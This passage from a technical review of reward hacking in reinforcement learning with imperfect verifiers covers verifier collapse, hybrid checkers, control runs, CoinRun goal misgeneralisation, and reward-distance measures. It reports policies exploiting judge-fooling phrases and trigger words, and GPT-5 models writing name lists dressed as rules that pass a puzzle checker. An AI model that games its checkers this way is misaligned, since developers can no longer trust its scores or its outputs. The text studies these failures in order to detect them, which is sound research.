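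A collapse is probably harder to reverse because the perfect verifier can only reward correct answers, and a collapsed policy produces few of them. If accuracy has fallen to 1%, a group of four responses has only a 4% chance of containing a correct answer, and a group with none produces no update. The perfect verifier therefore has to be used before the policy loses the skill. Policies can collapse quickly with natural verifiers too. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, 5 of 10 training runs against a language-model judge collapsed, mostly onto empty responses that became fixed within about 170 steps.

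In most of the repaired runs, the policy kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning, and the flawed verifier's false-positive rate still rose to 100%. The flawed verifier then gave every response the same reward, so all further learning came from the steps with the perfect verifier. The experiment did not test how well those steps would have worked alone.

Spreading the accurate checks randomly across responses may work better than reserving whole steps for them. If a perfect verifier regrades a random 20% of responses, a wrong answer containing the trigger earns its false reward 80% of the time. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, a trigger that worked 80% of the time caused no full collapse and one that worked 50% of the time went unexploited, whereas using a perfect verifier on every second step usually left the habit in place. Regrading a random half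 of the responses takes as many checks as that schedule, but it creates differences in reward within a group. Because this comparison draws on separate experiments, it is a good reason to test random checks but doesn't prove that they work better.

#### Hybrid verifiers

A hybrid verifier runs a low-compute check on every response and a more compute-intensive one on the uncertain cases. Rule-based mathematics checkers work well as the first check because the answers they accept are almost always right. Their rejections are less reliable. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct. TinyV, which rechecks such rejections, raised accuracy after training from 51.82% to 54.46% in one comparison and made each step take 6% longer.

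Rechecking rejections can also make a verifier worse, because the second checker may accept answers that the first one correctly rejected. Suppose the rule-based checker never accepts a wrong answer and rejects a share $\rho_1^-$ of correct ones. The second checker has error rates $\rho_2^+$ and $\rho_2^-$, which we assume don't depend on the first checker's verdict. The hybrid's Youden index is then

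$$J = 1 - \rho_2^+ - \rho_1^-\rho_2^-$$

which improves on the rule-based checker only if $\rho_2^+ < \rho_1^-(1-\rho_2^-)$. The rule-based checker and the language model that Cai and colleagues tested on MATH-500 would not meet this condition. The first rejected 10.4% of correct answers, and the second rejected 16.2% and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so combining them would lower $J$ from 0.90 to 0.65. To help, the second checker would have to accept fewer than 9% of wrong answers.

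Hybrids help more where rule-based checkers perform badly. Gupta and Joshi report that such checkers accept only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general science questions. A second checker that rejects 16.2% of correct answers would then raise $J$ even if it accepted about a third of wrong ones.

But a higher $J$ does not prevent exploitation. Under this scheme, every wrong answer that the rule-based checker rejects goes to the second checker, so a phrase that makes the second checker accept one earns a reward. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, single symbols and stock opening phrases raised the average false-positive rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, but only to 6.0% for OpenAI's o1.

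Using a smaller model as the second checker can also reduce the policy's final performance. Gupta and Joshi report that Plesner and colleagues' policy reached a reward of 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter checker, but levelled off at 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one.

Unit tests for code need the opposite kind of hybrid, which rechecks the programs that pass. Extra tests can catch wrong programs, but the tests have to be correct. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 61.9% of the extra tests that a language model wrote wrongly rejected the known correct solution.

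### How much target feedback each method needs

| Method | Target feedback | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared penalty | None during training, but labels on the reference policy's behaviour to set its strength | Good behaviour that the reference policy never shows |
| BARFI | Every new episode | Target rewards that the policy never earns |
| Gradient similarity | A batch at every update | Very noisy target gradients |
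| HEPO | Every episode of two policies | A proxy whose own policy is very poor |
| Accurate verifier at intervals | 10% to 50% of training steps in the experiments | Rapid collapse between checks |
| Rechecking rejections | None during training, but labelled answers to measure the second checker's errors | Phrases that fool the second checker |

BARFI and HEPO suit tasks in which the target reward is easy to calculate but rarely earned, such as reaching a goal. The proxy can guide the policy until it earns the target reward. If target labels are expensive, these methods save labels only by training on fewer episodes, because they still need target rewards for the new episodes they collect.

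Even occasional checks can take more time than human experts have. Egashira and colleagues' runs had 500 steps with 256 responses each, so grading every tenth step takes 12,800 perfect grades and grading every second step takes 64,000. At an hour per grade, 12,800 grades would take one expert more than six years of full-time work. A few hundred expert labels could instead be used to set the strength of a chi-squared penalty or measure a second checker's error rates, but they would not reveal errors that appear only after the policy changes its behaviour.

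## Testing whether a policy depends on the proxy reward

When a policy scores well after training on a proxy reward, developers still need to find out whether the proxy's content caused the improvement, whether the policy will follow the proxy where it differs from the target reward, and whether the two rewards differ enough to matter. Each question needs its own test, because answering one doesn't answer the others. On the hopper task, a policy trained on the negated reward still stayed upright. In the video game CoinRun, a policy learned the wrong goal even though its reward was correct.

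### Replacing the reward

The most direct test of whether a proxy reward's content affected the policy is to remove that content and retrain with the same data, starting model, algorithm and number of updates.

| Control run | What it means if the control does just as well |
|---|---|
| Zero reward | The data and the algorithm produced the improvement |
| Random reward | Which behaviour earned the reward did not matter |
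| Negated reward | Even the direction of the proxy did not matter |
| Target data alone | The auxiliary data added nothing |

The right control depends on the algorithm. GRPO makes no update when every response earns the same reward, so training on zeros returns the starting model, and random rewards are the useful comparison. In offline learning, training on zeros is a useful test because pessimism shapes the policy even without any reward. With a control variate, negating the proxy is uninformative because the estimated coefficient also changes sign and the update stays the same. Developers can instead shuffle the proxy values among the target episodes, which destroys the correlation.

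In experiments by Shao and colleagues, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 29.1 points, while training it with coin-flip rewards raised it by 21.4. The information about which answers were correct therefore added 7.7 points. It lowered the error rate from 29.2% to 21.5%, removing about a quarter of the errors left after training on coin flips.

The 7.7-point difference between correct and random rewards measures what developers would lose by replacing the correct reward with a coin flip. Correctness may have caused more than 7.7 of the 29.1 points, because correct rewards may teach some of the same habits that random rewards happen to strengthen, and might have done so without clipping. The difference also depends on the control. Rewarding any answer in a box added 13.8 points, so with that control the difference is 15.3.

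**A random-reward control needs more than one seed.** Of the eight random-reward runs behind Mao and colleagues' largest average gain, four did very well. The other four must have averaged between 8% and 17% accuracy at the end, close to the starting accuracy of 13.5%. A developer who ran this control once could have concluded either that random rewards were useless or that they worked very well.

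Choosing the best run or checkpoint by its test score also invalidates the random-reward control. Mao and colleagues' proof that random rewards carry no information about correctness holds only if every training decision, including when to stop, is independent of the correct answers.

**The test needs more than one model family.** Random rewards did not reliably help Shao and colleagues' Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, so the same subtraction would attribute any gain in those models entirely to correctness. The 7.7 points therefore depend on the model as well as the reward. This matters for the whole field because 44 of the 46 policy-training studies in Gupta and Joshi's review used a Qwen model.

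**Contaminated tests hide the difference between correct and proxy rewards.** If a model can recite the answers, almost any training that gets it to do so will raise its score, leaving little for the correct reward to improve. Wu and colleagues' probe, in which a model completes a truncated problem, takes little enough compute to run before every experiment. The table shows the percentage of problems each model completed word for word.

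| Test and model | First 80% shown | First 60% shown | First 40% shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.8 | 54.6 | 39.2 |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 16.7 | 0 | 0 |
| AIME 2025, Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0 | 0 | 0 |

Both models completed some AIME 2025 problems from the first 80% of the text, even though the problems are newer than the models. The end of a problem is often easy to guess, so the probe works better with 60% or less of the text and a second model for comparison.

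Qwen's low starting score with the default prompt inflates both gains (29.1 and 21.4) but not the difference between them, because both runs start from the same score.

The comparison with target data alone shows whether the auxiliary data were worth using, which is a more practical question. A proxy can beat a random reward and still fail this test. Both runs need the same number of target samples, including any that the developers used for tuning.

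### Moving the coin

A proxy that caused the improvement may still be harmless if the policy has learned to do what the developers wanted. To find out whether it has, we have to observe the policy in situations where pursuing the proxy and pursuing the target lead to different actions.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran this test with CoinRun, a game in which the player starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end, so "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. In the test, they put the coin in random places. The agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

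The training reward was correct here, so Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from a misspecified reward. The same test works for a misspecified proxy, as long as developers can construct a situation in which the two rewards favour different actions.

The test must also measure how often the agent dies or gets stuck, because falling into lava doesn't show which goal the agent was pursuing. It also needs a baseline for how often an agent that ignores the coin would hit it by accident. In a follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent that moved right at random got the coin 55.5% of the time, and the normally trained agent got it only 3.6 percentage points more often. Without the baseline, a success rate of 59% would look like evidence that the trained agent had partly learned to seek the coin. The extra 3.6 points may come entirely from avoiding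 monsters and lava.

An agent that ignores the coin might still have a goal other than moving right, such as reaching the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable, and the agent passed through it and kept going right in all 114 cases. The agent's value estimates would have wrongly suggested that the wall was its goal, because they were highest just before it. These estimates also barely changed when the coin was present, so the network that estimated values and the network that chose actions had learned different wrong goals.

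Sometimes the training data don't determine the right goal. In a maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time. This is a failure if the developers wanted it to seek lines, but not if they wanted it to seek yellow things, so they have to decide which goal they intended before they can interpret the test.

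A little training data in which the proxy and target goals differ can help a lot. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level during training was enough for the agent to find coins elsewhere. In a different maze, however, the agent kept heading for the usual corner until the rewarded region was quite large. Developers with few target samples therefore have a reason to collect them where the proxy and target differ.

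### A second checker for the same answer

Developers can often score a language model's answer in two ways. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) used puzzles about trains in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. The model reads a description of several trains and their cars, with each train labeled as eastbound or westbound, and has to write a logical rule that explains the labels. A good rule might be that trains with a red car go east.

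The usual checker applies the rule to the trains in the puzzle and compares the resulting labels with the correct ones. It therefore passes an answer that merely lists each train's label, such as "train 0 goes east". The second checker renames all the trains and cars but leaves their colours and other properties unchanged, so a list of names fails and only a real rule still works. An answer that passes only the first check can therefore be identified as a shortcut without an expert reading it.

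Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 puzzles. On the 250 hardest, the choice of checker reverses the order of three OpenAI models:

| Model | Passes both checkers | Passes only the usual one | Score with the usual checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 24% | 68% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |

Some shortcuts were hard to spot by eye. For example, GPT-5 wrote that a train goes east if it contains one of several cars identified by name, which is a list written in the form of a rule.

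More reasoning effort produced both more shortcuts that exploited the checker and more real solutions. As GPT-5 mini went from low to high effort, shortcuts on the hardest puzzles rose from none to 59, while the share of puzzles it solved properly rose from 8% to 44%.

Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to RLVR because models trained without it produced none. This comparison is weak evidence because they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and because two of the three Olmo models trained with RLVR also took no shortcuts.

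Their training experiment is more convincing. They trained Olmo-3-7B for about 500 steps with the usual checker as the reward, and again with the second checker, tracking both checkers' scores on a scale of 0 to 10. With the usual checker as the reward, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The usual checker's score then kept rising while the second checker's levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points. With the second checker as the reward, the gap stayed near zero. There was only one run per checker, on one type of puzzle, so the experiment shows that a flawed checker can cause shortcuts but not how often this happens.

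A second checker is most useful as a test if developers keep it out of training. Once they use it as the reward, training encourages the policy to exploit its errors too, and developers need a different measurement to detect them.

### A leaky test suite that did little harm

A gap between the two scores does not always mean that training has gone wrong. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) compared training on a test suite with known holes against training on a stronger one. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main comparison and the threshold for a harmful effect before collecting the data.

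Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 short Python problems from MBPP. In one set of runs, the reward was based on the original tests, about three per problem. In the other, it was based on a newer suite with about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Everything else was the same, including the five random seeds and 400 steps of GRPO. Zhang then scored both sets of models on 292 held-out problems with the newer type of test.

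| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Extra training reward with the leaky tests | 8.37 points |
| Held-out advantage of the stronger tests | 0.20 points |
| 90% interval for that advantage | −0.42 to 0.74 points |
| Threshold fixed in advance | 1.5 points |

The leaky tests inflated the training reward but did not measurably change what the model could do. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the harm was 0.75 points, well below the threshold. The held-out scoring may even have favoured the runs with stronger tests, because it used the same type of test as their reward.

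However, training with either suite improved the model by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on held-out MBPP problems and 1.6 to 1.7 points on a second benchmark. A loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of the improvement, so the study is stronger evidence against a large absolute effect than against a large relative one.

Zhang's evidence suggests that the leaky tests rewarded mistakes the model was already making. Among the programs that earned a reward, the share that failed the newer tests stayed at around 15% throughout training. Among programs that the leaky tests accepted, untrained models made 9 of the 11 most persistent errors at least as often as trained ones. The share of rewarded programs that failed the newer tests also showed no growth in 800-step runs with two other small models, although a moderate rise could have gone undetected for one of them.

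GRPO also did little to favor wrong programs that passed over correct ones. If a group of responses contains both a correct program and a wrong one that passes, both receive the same advantage. All the reinforcement goes to wrong programs only when every passing program in the group is wrong, which happened in about 12% of the groups with at least one pass. Even then, a wrong program that passes on one problem is useless on the next, unlike the trigger word "python" in Egashira and colleagues' experiments.

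The timing of the gap may help distinguish the two situations. In Helff and colleagues' run, the gap opened halfway through training, when the model began using the shortcut. In Zhang's run, the false rewards were present from the first steps and did not become more common. A growing gap is better evidence of exploitation than a large one, though two small studies are weak support for a general rule.

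Before training, developers can predict on which problems a test suite will pass incorrect programs. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and measured what share of the programs that passed the original tests failed the newer ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false rewards during training. On problems that this audit flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the newer tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

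The newer tests are also an imperfect target reward. Zhang audited all 2,821 apparent false rewards and found that only 48% went to programs that were definitely wrong. In many other cases, the newer tests rejected acceptable code or used inputs that the problem did not allow. Developers who track a second score should therefore check a sample of the disagreements by hand before blaming the policy.

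### How far apart two rewards are

All these tests require a trained policy. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) compares the reward functions directly, because a policy trained on a bad reward can still behave well. Suppose the target reward ranks three places A, B, C and the proxy ranks them A, C, B. A policy trained on either reward goes to A. If A later becomes unreachable, the policy trained on the proxy goes to C, which the target ranks last.

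Their measure is called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first removes any potential-based shaping. Let $m(s)$ be the average reward for taking a random action in state $s$ and landing in a random next state, both drawn from distributions that the developers choose, and let $\bar m$ be the average of $m$ over random states. EPIC replaces each reward with

$$R(s,a,s') - m(s) + \gamma\,\left(m(s') - \bar m\right)$$

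If shaping has added $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward, $m(s)$ falls by $\Phi(s)$ and $m(s')$ falls by $\Phi(s')$, apart from constants that cancel, so the adjusted reward stays the same. EPIC then takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions and converts it into a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Positive scaling and added constants don't change the correlation, so they don't affect the distance. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for a reward and its negation.

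The EPIC distance can depend heavily on the chosen transitions. For example, the biased proxy adds 1.2 to the reward for action 3. In a one-step task, EPIC's first stage only subtracts a constant, so the distance depends on the plain correlation between the proxy and the true reward.

| Share of actions 1, 2 and 3 in the data | Correlation | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | −0.43 | 0.85 |
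| 50%, 48%, 2% | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the two rewards look identical, yet a policy trained on the proxy would choose action 3 and earn nothing.

EPIC's guarantee accounts for this. Gleave and colleagues proved that a policy that is optimal for the proxy loses at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R \rVert_2\, D}{1-\gamma}$$

of target return, where $R$ is the target reward. $K$ is a number large enough that the best policies under the two rewards make no transition more than $K$ times as often as it occurs in the data. In the second row, the proxy's best policy always takes an action that makes up 2% of the data, so $K$ is 50 and the bound is too loose to be useful. In the last row, no finite $K$ exists and the guarantee does not apply.

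Gleave and colleagues recommend data that cover every plausible transition, and in their experiments EPIC gave similar results across a range of such choices. Such coverage is realistic for a small control task, but no sample covers every response a language model could give. A low EPIC distance, like a low error rate on a test set, may therefore not hold outside the sample.

EPIC does not use the environment's dynamics, so its guarantee holds even in untested environments. For the same reason, it needs rewards for impossible transitions, such as a gripper passing through a cup. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward model is not trained on such transitions and may score them inaccurately.

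Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, take the dynamics into account. Besides shaping and scale, their family of measures removes any difference that averages out over the next state. For instance, paying 10 when a fair coin lands heads is equivalent to paying 5 for every toss. One way to do this is to replace each reward with

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\left[R(s,a,S') + \gamma V^\pi(S')\right] - V^\pi(s)$$

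where $V^\pi(s)$ is the return that a fixed policy $\pi$ would collect from state $s$. This is how much better action $a$ is than the policy's usual behaviour. STARC then scales both sets of numbers to length 1 and measures the distance between them. A distance of zero means that the two rewards rank all policies in that environment identically.

STARC's guarantees are stronger than EPIC's. They cover every pair of policies, including the partly trained ones that developers get in practice, whereas EPIC's bound covers only optimal policies. STARC also bounds the worst-case loss from below, so a large distance means that some policy change raises the proxy reward but lowers the target reward, though training may not find it. In Skalse and colleagues' experiments, STARC distances tracked the worst-case loss more closely than EPIC distances did.

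A STARC distance holds only for the dynamics used to calculate it, so two rewards with a distance of zero in a simulator may rank policies differently on the real robot. In a large task, developers usually have to estimate the averages from samples, so the estimated distance again depends on the choice of data.

Both distances measure an angle. Half the distance between two vectors of length 1 at an angle $\theta$ is $\sin(\theta/2)$, so the 26-degree example of early stopping has a distance of 0.22. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) puts almost all pairs of rewards near 0.5 on this scale. However, randomly chosen directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular, which gives 0.71 by this formula. In either case, a distance in the middle of the scale is poor evidence that a proxy is good.

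Measuring these distances requires target rewards for many transitions. Gleave and colleagues suggest collecting a limited number of target labels once, fitting a model to them, and comparing every candidate proxy with that model. If the model is within a distance $\epsilon$ of the true target, which is difficult to establish, each proxy's real distance is at most the measured distance plus $\epsilon$.

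### What to report

Published experiments often omit the numbers needed for these tests. Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol for RLVR, and three of its items are most relevant here.

One test is to measure the verifier's error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, because accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide to accuracy on those outputs. In one cited study, a verifier that worked without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. False positives and false negatives need separate figures, because a policy can exploit false positives but mostly learns to avoid responses that trigger false negatives.

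This doesn't have to take many expert labels. With 100 wrong answers, the standard error of a 10% false-positive rate is 3 percentage points, and even 20 would be enough to detect a rise to nearly 100%. But wrong answers become scarce as the policy improves. If it is right 90% of the time, an expert has to grade about 1,000 randomly chosen responses to find 100 wrong ones. Grading a sample of the accepted responses takes less work and directly measures how much of the reward goes to wrong answers.

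Plotting the target reward beside the proxy reward throughout training shows when they diverge, and reporting the final checkpoint as well as the best one shows whether the policy later got worse. Average accuracy can hide losses on individual problems. Gupta and Joshi describe models trained without reference answers that lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7% new ones, while their average accuracy with one attempt stayed level or rose. They therefore also ask for results on each problem and with several attempts per problem.

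Under the protocol, researchers test more than one model family and either run several seeds or report a measure of variance. They also train with random rewards and with rewards based only on format, as controls. They probe for contamination and use tests newer than the models.

The protocol is written for language models, but most of it carries over to simulated control. The equivalent of a verifier's error rate is the correlation between proxy and target returns, measured on the policy's own episodes at the start and end of training. Results on several robots replace results on several model families. Every result should be reported alongside a run trained on target data alone, with the same number of target samples.
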